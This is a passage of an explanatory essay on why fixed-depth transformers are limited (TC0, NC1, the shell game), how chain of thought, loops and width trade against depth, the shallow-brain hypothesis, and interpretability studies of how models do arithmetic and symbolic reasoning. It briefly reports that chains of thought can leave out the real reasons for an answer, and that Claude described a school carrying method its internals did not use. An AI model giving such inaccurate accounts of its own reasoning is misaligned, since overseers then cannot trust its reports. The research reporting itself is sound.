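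Mathematicians call this the word problem of the permutation group S5. With three or four cups, the order of the swaps still matters, but the rearrangements have a simpler structure that lets a TC0 circuit find the answer in a fixed number of rounds of counting. The rearrangements of five cups lack that structure. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, so any problem in that class can be rewritten as a list of cup shuffles. A shallow circuit for the five-cup problem would therefore give a shallow circuit for every problem in NC1.

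Reasoning often involves keeping track of a changing state. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) gives the examples of following the characters in a story, analysing chess moves and executing code.

### Has anyone proved the conjecture?

Nobody has proved that a shallow circuit can't solve the cups problem. The claim rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Old conjectures in complexity theory have been resolved one after another in 2026, but this one still appears to be open. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called it a central open question to find a problem that provably needs more than polynomially many gates in TC0. In September, He and colleagues marked the conjecture as open.

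The November results did not include a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In a post the next day, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) adds exact answers to long-standing questions about multiplying matrices and computing Fourier transforms, and predicts that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Neither post mentions TC0 or NC1. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, builds on the November results and obtains new lower bounds for ordinary Boolean circuits, but these are only superlinear. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that constant-depth circuits for a problem such as the cups need more than polynomially many gates.

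A widely believed conjecture can still be false. Aaronson also mentions that, in the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long the hardest logic puzzles must take to solve. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a transformer of some fixed depth might be able to follow the cups. Other limits could still hold, because Merrill and Sabharwal derive some of theirs from the weaker assumption that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time (the class P). Under that assumption, for example, a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations.

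### How writing adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem does not cover a model that reads back its own output, as a model with a chain of thought does. In the shell game, such a model can write down the new order of the cups after every swap. To write each line, it needs only the previous line and the next swap, and one pass is deep enough for that. Writing a thousand lines gives the model at least a thousand successive passes.

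How much this helps depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length n of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems, which assume logarithmic precision:

| Length of the chain | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
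| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

A short chain therefore adds almost nothing in theory, while a chain about as long as the input is enough to solve the cups example. The results for linear and polynomial chains use a simplified form of attention that averages over the positions with the highest score.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine's head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer has no tape, but it can write a log of what the machine did at each step. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, looks for the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there. Each of these operations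 is shallow, but repeating them at every step makes the whole computation deep.

These proofs concern what a model can compute in principle. Whether trained models use their chains in this way is a matter for experiments.

### Erasing the chain

There are reasons to doubt that the text of a chain matters. Some experiments have shown that models can gain accuracy from meaningless filler tokens, and others that a chain often leaves out the real reasons for an answer. He and colleagues tackle the question with mathematics. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. A task is serial if its ceiling stays below 100% on long inputs, and maximally serial if a shallow circuit can do no better than guess. They then prove three theorems, which hold for every transformer however its developers trained it:

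- **Necessity.** If something that does not depend on the chain's content replaces the chain, such as filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy drops to the ceiling or below. Filler makes the circuit wider without making it deeper.
- **Depth.** No shallow computation can write the chains of a model that beats the ceiling, or even come close. The amount by which the model beats the ceiling is a minimum for the distance between its chains and any shallow imitation, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model scores 100% on a task with a ceiling of 1 in 60, that distance is at least 0.98.
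- **Locality.** Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it. All the serial work happens in the chain.

He and colleagues tested the theorems on a close relative of the five-cup problem called A5. It uses only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this task is maximally serial. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate result solved every problem, on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When these written steps were replaced with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. The same replacements reduced accuracy to that level from between 71% and 80% in models that had also been through reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer.

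Transformers without a chain of thought did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. Two-layer networks kept track of about the first 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110.

The same experiments also show that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to depth. On one simpler group, a shallow circuit could in theory be right every time, but the models without a chain of thought scored only 25% at the longest length because training did not produce that circuit. Models trained to write only every second or k-th result also stayed at chance, although a single pass can easily combine two or three rearrangements.

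The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the A5 task in words, as rotations of an object. With its full chain, the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), got 62% right on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3% at any length, and they did equally badly on groups that a shallow circuit can handle. Theorems about growing inputs can't explain failure on lists of only four rotations. The models had probably just not learned to do such a task without writing anything down. The low scores with a chain also show that letting a model write out its steps does not guarantee that they are correct.

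He and colleagues found that four open reasoning models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on the problem set MATH-500 when filler replaced their finished chains of thought. On AIME, an American school competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. Larger models solved more of the MATH-500 problems without a chain, up to a third of them, but the share of problems that needed one stayed about the same.

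Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. This is probably because one of the sentences states the answer and the model only has to find it. The results of cutting the chain short fit this explanation. Given only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 problems, and that half already contained the right answer in 38% of cases.

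These losses show that the models depend heavily on what they write. They do not show that the problems are serial in the theorists' sense, because nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or AIME. They also do not show how well a network would do if developers had trained it to answer directly from the start. An older experiment with a much weaker model is more relevant to that question. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answers to school word problems. It scored 5.2%, while a version trained to write out the steps scored 20.6%.

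### When a chain helps and when it doesn't

If chains of thought help by adding depth, they should help most on tasks that take many steps and hardly at all on tasks that take few. Kurtulush (2026) tested this with three models from 2024 in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. Each model answered the same questions twice, once almost immediately and once after writing out its reasoning.

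| Test | Kind of question | Change with a chain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | −29, +9 and +23 |

On the mathematics problems, accuracy without a chain of thought fell as the number of steps rose, while accuracy with one stayed roughly level, as the depth account predicts. Kurtulush had also expected chains to lower accuracy on questions that mostly require recalling a fact, but they didn't. In programming, the smallest model did much worse when it reasoned first, while the largest did much better.

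The pattern is clear, but its link to complexity theory is loose. Kurtulush classes GSM8K with the hardest problems in P, although its questions take between two and eight steps, so the task has a fixed depth. When another language model sorted individual questions by the type of computation they require, its agreement with Kurtulush's labels was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well short of the 0.7 target Kurtulush had set beforehand. The high scores without a chain on the science questions may also reflect answers the models had seen in training. The study is best read as evidence that these models can reliably do only a few steps of arithmetic without writing them down.

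### Loops inside the network

A network can also add depth by running its layers repeatedly and passing its internal numbers, instead of words, from one round to the next. Two small systems from 2025 made this idea popular.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. Its creators argued that the fixed depth of transformers confines them to complexity classes such as TC0, and they based their remedy on the brain's slow and fast rhythms. A fast module takes several steps for every step of a slow one, and an outer loop then feeds the result back in for refinement. They reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with no chain of thought and no pre-training on text. Each puzzle in that test gives a few examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

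ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 2%. It then tested which parts of the system produced the gain. The two-speed design mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM. The outer loop mattered a great deal, particularly during training, when the model learned to improve on its own earlier attempts. The training data also mattered a great deal, and it included many altered versions of the worked examples from the test puzzles. HRM had therefore learned to solve a particular set of puzzles, not to reason in general.

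The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a few months later, supports this diagnosis. It drops the hierarchy and applies one two-layer network repeatedly to a draft answer. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's size, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On very hard sudokus it reached 87%, compared with HRM's 55%.

These results are good evidence that repeated refinement can make up for a lack of size on narrow tasks, but they don't show that loops avoid the limits set by the theorems. He and colleagues prove that their results apply to hidden internal states as well as to words. A network that repeats its layers a fixed number of times is still a shallow circuit, and both small models normally stop after 16 rounds of refinement. To do better on a serial task, a looped network needs more rounds as the input grows, just as a chain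 of thought needs more steps. It may need fewer steps than a chain of thought, because each round can carry much more information than a single token.

### Real inputs and real training

These limits all concern inputs that grow without end. They guarantee that a given network will fail once the input is long enough, but they don't specify that length. Kurtulush calculates it for one case, using a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. The theorem shows that a transformer with a given number of layers can't compose a certain chain of functions in a single pass once the prompt is long enough. For a model with 28 layers, it guarantees failure only when the prompt's length is a number with more than 10^34 digits. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise accept that practical transformers may solve hard problems when the input is fairly short. The ten rounds of merging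 that a thousand cup swaps require would, on paper, fit easily into a network with dozens of layers.

The positive theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Huang and colleagues proved that training can find such weights in a simple case, where a one-layer transformer is trained in the usual way to follow a changing state and write down each step. It learned tasks as hard as the five cups. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve these tasks without a chain.

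How far the skill carried over to longer problems depended on the task. When only one action could lead from any given state to any other, the model could handle far longer lists than it had trained on. In tasks like the cups, many different shuffles move a given cup to the same place. This similarity led the model to attend to irrelevant parts of the text, so it could solve only lists a few times longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues proved that self-training can overcome this. The model solves problems twice as long as before, trains on its own solutions, and repeats the process.

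Reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct final answers, without being shown the steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed whether such rewards can be enough to teach step-by-step reasoning. In their task, the model receives the jumbled links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain containing that point. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, rewarded only for the right endpoint, learns to follow the chain link by link, even though slower, wandering methods would earn nearly the same reward. But it learns this only if training includes enough easy examples that start close to the end. Without them, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially many training steps, because it almost never reaches the right answer through reasoning that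 the reward could reinforce.

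## Does AI lack the brain's fast, shallow pathways?

The theorems about shallow circuits suggest that a forward pass has too few successive steps. Some neuroscientists have the opposite worry, because the brain does a great deal in very few steps. They suspect that AI's deep stacks of layers leave out whatever makes this possible. The idea is older than deep learning and began as an argument for neural networks.

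### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, two of the early connectionists, compared the speed of neurons with the speed of thought. A neuron needs several milliseconds to gather its inputs and pass on a signal. A person needs about half a second to recognise an object. If each step takes about 5 milliseconds, the sum is simple:

500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds = 100 steps

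The brain can recognise an object in about half a second, which isn't enough time for much more than a hundred steps one after another. A computer's components are about a million times faster than neurons, so a program can take many millions of steps in that time.

The argument limits the depth of the computation but not the total work, because the brain has about 100 billion neurons that can all work at once. It was first aimed at symbolic AI. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) doubted any model that depends on central control, data structures or symbol manipulation, because nobody could see how neurons would run such a model. A program that handles symbols one operation at a time would soon use up its hundred steps.

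Counted in layers, a current network such as a 28-layer transformer is well within the hundred-step limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted thousands of steps in one forward pass, but those steps are elementary operations, whereas a real neuron combines thousands of inputs in a single step. An artificial network also needs five to eight layers to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, according to research cited in *How deep is the brain?*. At that rate, a hundred steps in the brain equal 500 to 800 artificial layers. The conversion is crude, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is too deep.

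The limit also applies only to quick mental acts, such as recognising a face or understanding a short sentence. Someone working on a proof for an hour has time for about 720,000 steps, so the argument is compatible with the view that serial problems need a long chain of thought.

### The cortex as one layer

Deep learning's layered design comes from the visual cortex, where early areas respond to edges and later ones to shapes and faces. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru accept that this hierarchy exists and is useful, but they object that it leaves out the direct links between every cortical area and the structures beneath the cortex, including the thalamus, striatum and brainstem.

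In the standard account of how the brain controls eye movements, a signal travels up from the primary visual cortex to the posterior parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field. But each of these areas also has its own connection to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The colliculus can therefore use output from the primary visual cortex before the frontal eye field has processed the signal.

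Experiments suggest that these direct connections matter. Suzuki and colleagues cite a study in which animals could not learn to blink at a visual cue without the neurons that connect the primary visual cortex to the brainstem. In another, similar neurons in the primary touch area were crucial for detecting contact with the whiskers. Researchers have also found that several visual areas at different levels respond to a brief image almost simultaneously, which is hard to explain if each responds only after the one below it.

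Suzuki and colleagues argue that, for the structures beneath it, the whole cortex is "essentially one giant layer". Its roughly 100,000 columns, each with about 10,000 cells, can all send their results down in parallel. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, then select among these results by inhibiting the rest. This arrangement would be fast, and it would let the brain combine a detail, such as the angle of a line, with something abstract, such as a face, without passing the detail up through every level. It would also simplify some learning. Once the cortex has useful features, the brain can attach a response to them by adjusting only the last set of connections.

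The anatomy is well established, but *How deep is the brain?* describes the computational principles of such an architecture as "relatively unknown". "Shallow" refers to the number of areas a signal crosses, not to how much processing happens inside them. Each column contains its own circuit, with loops and six layers of cells, so the proposal amounts to a wide array of small but fairly deep networks. This architecture is not evidence that a few layers of simple artificial neurons would be enough.

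### A model with two routes

Lee, Baracco and colleagues, including Suzuki and Pennartz, turned the hypothesis into a working model in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (2026). The model plays a simple game on a screen of 16 by 32 pixels, where a small bar appears, followed by two squares. If the bar is horizontal, the model must look towards the brighter square, and if it is vertical, the model must look away from that square. Looking towards a bright object is close to a reflex, and looking away requires suppressing it.

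The fast route receives only the brightness of the two squares, not the bar, so it always favours the brighter square. The deep route is a small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors across an image. It extracts the rule from the bar and stores it, then compares the squares and selects the correct one. When the rule is to look away, a connection from the deep route silences the fast one. Each route feeds two motor neurons, one for left and one for right, and whichever neuron reaches a fixed threshold first determines where the model looks.

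The model chose correctly almost every time under both rules. Its average reaction times were close to those from an earlier eye-movement experiment:

| | Towards the brighter square | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 189 ms | 241 ms |
| Experiment | 179 ms | 231 ms |

Looking away took 52 milliseconds longer in both. The exact match is partly luck, because individual trials varied by about that much and the times depend on how quickly the artificial neurons respond. But Lee and colleagues took that response speed from physiology instead of fitting it to the experiment, and the wiring makes responses to the harder rule slower.

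They then replaced the convolutional network with a predictive-coding network, which learns by predicting its own input and correcting its errors. The pattern of reaction times was the same. They also found that when both routes were active, the fast route decided most of the easy trials and the deep route most of the hard ones. This last finding needs care because the paper defines difficulty as the difference in brightness between the squares, which, taken literally, would make the most obvious choices the hardest.

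The model explains how a brain might trade speed against flexibility, but it is weaker evidence about what AI lacks. When the rule is to look away, the deep route gets the right answer on its own, which suggests that the fast route adds speed but no new ability. Lee and colleagues also wired in the step that applies the rule to the squares, so the model did not have to learn it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the conclusion by EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that publicised the work, that current AI "may well be missing an important principle of how the brain works".

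### Wide instead of deep

A more direct way to find out whether AI needs its depth is to build shallow networks and make them wider. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* (Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2022) revisits an old theorem that a perceptron with one hidden layer can, with enough neurons, solve any classification problem whose training examples don't contradict each other. Minsky and Papert's proofs don't rule this out, because they apply only to networks where what each detector sees is limited. But on a maze problem that Kirdin and colleagues analyse, the shallow network needs an exponentially large number of neurons, and a deep network is far more efficient.

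In *Efficient shallow learning as an alternative to deep learning*, Meir, Tevet and colleagues (2023) at Bar-Ilan University in Israel tested the trade between depth and width. They started with LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They widened the network by adding filters, the pattern detectors of a convolutional network.

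| Network | Filters in the first layer | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 6 | 77% |
| LeNet, widened | 27 | 86.3% |
| VGG-16, 16 layers | 64 | 93.5% |

The error fell along a regular curve, in which d is the number of filters in the first layer and A is a constant:

error = A ÷ d^0.41

If the curve continues, a wide enough LeNet can reach any accuracy. By this formula it would match VGG-16 at somewhere around 150 filters, more than five times as many as in the widened network in the table. Meir and colleagues estimate that the wide network would then need less than 60% of VGG-16's arithmetic per training step. Bar-Ilan's press release went further. In it, a member of the team says that they have shown that a shallow network ["can achieve the same classification success rates"](placeholder)

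 as deep ones. What the Bar-Ilan University group had measured was 86.3%, and the rest was extrapolation.

Halving the error takes more than five times as many filters and about 32 times as much arithmetic. Widening VGG-16 reduced its error at nearly the same rate, so extra width helps deep networks too. Today's graphics chips also handle very wide networks badly. A LeNet with 2,304 filters took about 900 times as long per training round as the original.

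Simone Scardapane of Sapienza University in Rome told the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) that the idea was "actually not new". Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, had already trained shallow networks to mimic the outputs of deep ones. The shallow networks were nearly as accurate as the deep ones at recognising speech sounds and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, but for the photographs they needed a convolutional layer and 30 times as many parameters. A follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), found that with about as many parameters as the deep networks, shallow ones trained this way could not reach high accuracy without several convolutional layers. Shallow networks can therefore represent more than they learn through ordinary training, but they may need a deep network to imitate.

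Later work from Bar-Ilan shows where depth matters most. In *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (2023), Meir, Tzach and colleagues trained the full VGG-16 network, froze its early layers, and trained a new output layer to classify photographs from those layers' outputs.

| Categories | After 2 layers | After 4 | After 7 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.7% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
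| 10 | 72% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| 100 | 35.2% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 75.2% |

With three categories, the network reaches most of its final accuracy by the second layer. With a hundred, accuracy more than doubles between the second layer and the tenth. According to the paper, each filter responds to a few categories and also, by mistake, to others, and these false responses become rarer with each layer. The experiment doesn't measure how well a two-layer network designed to work alone would do, since these early layers were trained to provide input to the later ones. But it gives no reason to expect results on ten categories to carry over to harder tasks.

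A network can also manage with fewer layers by reusing them. CORnet-S, a wide, shallow network modelled on the primate visual system, feeds its signals back through the same layers. Martin Schrimpf, one of its developers, told MIT's McGovern Institute (2020) that the design lost hardly any performance, and that "you can get away without really deep networks". But each repetition adds successive steps, as in the looped networks of the previous section.

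### Short paths in deep networks

Many deep networks already contain short paths. A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output:

output = x + f(x)

Here x is the input and f is the function the block computes. A signal can pass through f or go around it, so each block doubles the number of routes. Of the eight routes through three blocks, one avoids every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Thirty blocks give more than a billion routes, most of which pass through about half the blocks. Transformers use skip connections throughout, so their later layers can combine simple features from early layers with abstract ones. This gives transformers much of the flexibility that the brain would have under the shallow brain hypothesis.

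Lee and colleagues reply that their fast route differs from a skip connection, which bypasses part of a single hierarchy. Their model has two separate systems that compete and meet only at the motor neurons, so it can act as soon as the fast route is ready. A network with skip connections has to wait for its longest route, because it adds all its routes together before producing an output.

### Does intelligence need what the brain has?

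The brain may have fast pathways for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Neurons are slow, so an animal that waited for every level of its cortex to respond might be eaten, whereas a chip can run through dozens of layers in a small fraction of a second. The pathways may also be inherited. Lee and colleagues note that the superior colliculus and similar circuits evolved early, for quick reactions, and that the expanded cortex came later and became able to override them. An engineer who starts from scratch doesn't have to keep the older system. The argument about easier learning is also weaker for computers, because they can easily adjust every layer by backpropagation.

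Language models can do original mathematics even though the standard transformer has no separate fast route to its output, which is evidence against the strong version of the claim. They also have a rough equivalent of the brain's division of labour, since a model can answer an easy question at once and write a long chain of thought for a hard one. A separate fast route seems most likely to help when a system must react quickly, as when a robot has to catch itself after slipping. Roboticists tried something similar decades ago with the subsumption architecture, in which separate layers for tasks such as avoiding obstacles and reaching a goal all receive sensor data and issue commands in parallel.

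Suzuki and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI built on their hypothesis would outperform conventional designs in some applications, particularly those that combine features from different levels. Lee and colleagues didn't test that prediction, because they compared the two-route model with eye-movement data and not with a leading AI system. The Bar-Ilan experiments didn't test it either, since they used small image classifiers with a single route. Skip connections are the short paths that have clearly improved leading systems, by making much deeper networks practical to train.

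<!-- Editor: in "Wide instead of deep", the quotation "can achieve the same classification success rates" carries a stray link target, "(placeholder)". Delete the link and keep the quoted words. -->

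## Do networks learn rules or a collection of shortcuts?

A network's design limits what it can compute, and training determines which of those computations it performs. Two networks can give the same right answers for different reasons, much as one pupil works out a sum while another remembers the answer. To tell such networks apart, researchers have to look inside them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

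### How researchers look inside

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number it computes, but there are billions of these numbers, all unlabeled. Researchers usually start by finding a part of the network whose activity rises and falls with something meaningful, such as a mention of Texas. A network can carry information that it never uses, so this correlation doesn't show that the part affects the output. To test that, they change the part's activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

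*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found features, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

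The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step. But it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step reasoning.

### Adding on a circle

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from a tiny network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113).

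The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

By then the network was turning each number into an angle. A full circle stands for 113, so 100 is 100/113 of a turn:

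```
100        →  318.6°
 50        →  159.3°
100 + 50   →  477.9°, the same direction as 117.9°
117.9°     →  37
```

Wrapping around the circle performs the subtraction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an angle of 370° has the same cosine as one of 10° because the rotation has passed a full turn.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

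cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1, the maximum, but on this circle 38 would score 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by using five faster circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another. If the five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 38 about −2.

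Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's activity. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the circular method had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when a training setting that favours small weights had removed those answers.

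This network learned a rule, though not one taught in schools. The rule covers only 113 numbers, and each has its own input unit, so if a number never appeared in training, the network would not have learned where to place it on the circles. Marcus identified the same gap in older networks.

Training settings also affect what a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different settings produced different circuits for this task, but argues that these circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm.

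A network can follow a rule even when its workings look disordered. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition once each number is rewritten as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses these exponents instead of the numbers, a few clean frequencies appear, and the network again turns out to be adding angles.

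### Variables in a language model

A network that does nothing but modular addition has every reason to learn it properly. Language models have to do thousands of things, and nobody trains them specifically to handle variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables anyway. They used the kind of ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants, but built them from random tokens:

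```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
```

The answer is "ks". The tokens are arbitrary, so statistical associations between them can't help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of such problems right after two examples. Yang and colleagues traced its success to three groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token position to another.

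| Heads | Where | What they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early layers | Compare the tokens in a row and mark their roles | "iac" matches "iac", so both are A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle layers | Predict the next role from the earlier rows | The row should end with A |
| Retrieval | Late layers | Fetch the token that has that role in the current row | A is "ks" |

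Yang and colleagues tested whether the early and middle heads carry a role rather than just a particular token. They made a second prompt by swapping the first two tokens in every row, which changes the pattern to ABB but leaves "ks" as the missing token. They then copied the heads' activity from the second prompt into the first. If the heads carried the token "ks", this would change nothing, since the answer is the same in both prompts. Instead, the model moved towards "ixe", the token with role B in the first prompt, as expected if the heads carried that role.

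For the retrieval heads, they kept the ABA pattern and swapped only the two tokens in the last row, which made "ixe" the answer to the second prompt. Copying these heads' activity changed the token as predicted. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of a right answer to zero. When they switched off other heads instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 to have the same effect.

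The same three stages appeared in the other large models tested, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. GPT-2, the oldest of the four families, was the exception. It did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

These variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output also depends partly on the particular tokens. But when Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the rule from that output, it was more than 98% accurate on tokens that were not in its training data. Some of the activity must therefore represent the role in the same way regardless of the token.

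A more serious qualification is that the mechanism may not be fully general. The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, but in the word analogies, different relations often depended on different heads. The models therefore seem to have several specialised versions of the mechanism, whereas a textbook symbol system would apply the same one to any content.

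Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the claim that designers must build in symbol processing, and as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that human-like thought requires it in some form. The evidence that it needn't be built in is strong, though transformers do have a built-in way to compare tokens and look them up. The support for Fodor and Pylyshyn is weaker, because finding symbols in networks that succeed doesn't show that a network without them would fail.

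### Arithmetic from many small clues

The mechanism for ordinary arithmetic is much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Neurons in the middle and later layers then build up the answer, with about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, doing nearly all of the computation.

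In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others are active when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers or passes information to later neurons, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

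They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type. On sums that fit that type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Other types still pushed towards the right answer, so no single type was essential. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

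In the modular-addition network, a rule eventually replaced memorised answers. Pythia, a model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, kept relying on the heuristics. They already accounted for most of its arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do sums well, and later training added to them.

This is good evidence that these models did not use the method taught in schools. But they could hardly have used it, because they receive a number such as 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. They chose the categories of heuristic themselves by looking at the neurons' activity. Modular multiplication also looked like a jumble until someone tried a better description, although nobody has yet found one that reduces these heuristics to a single rule.

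### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is partly a rule and partly a set of shortcuts. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at the same time. One adds roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get an estimate of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

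Neither route can produce the exact sum on its own, but together they can. Exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in a given digit, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit picks out the right answer. The method doesn't need a separate step for carrying, because the estimate already accounts for the carry.

The estimate is a heuristic because it is only approximately right. The route for last digits is harder to classify. It works for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, so it is general like a rule, but the final 5 comes from something like a memorised table. Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit features active in text with no explicit sum, such as tables and citations, where the model needed to add two numbers to predict the next one and a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped.

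When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is how people explain addition in its training texts. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it.

### Orbits without gravity

In the examples so far, the question was how a network reaches answers that it usually gets right. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has also learned the law behind its data. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

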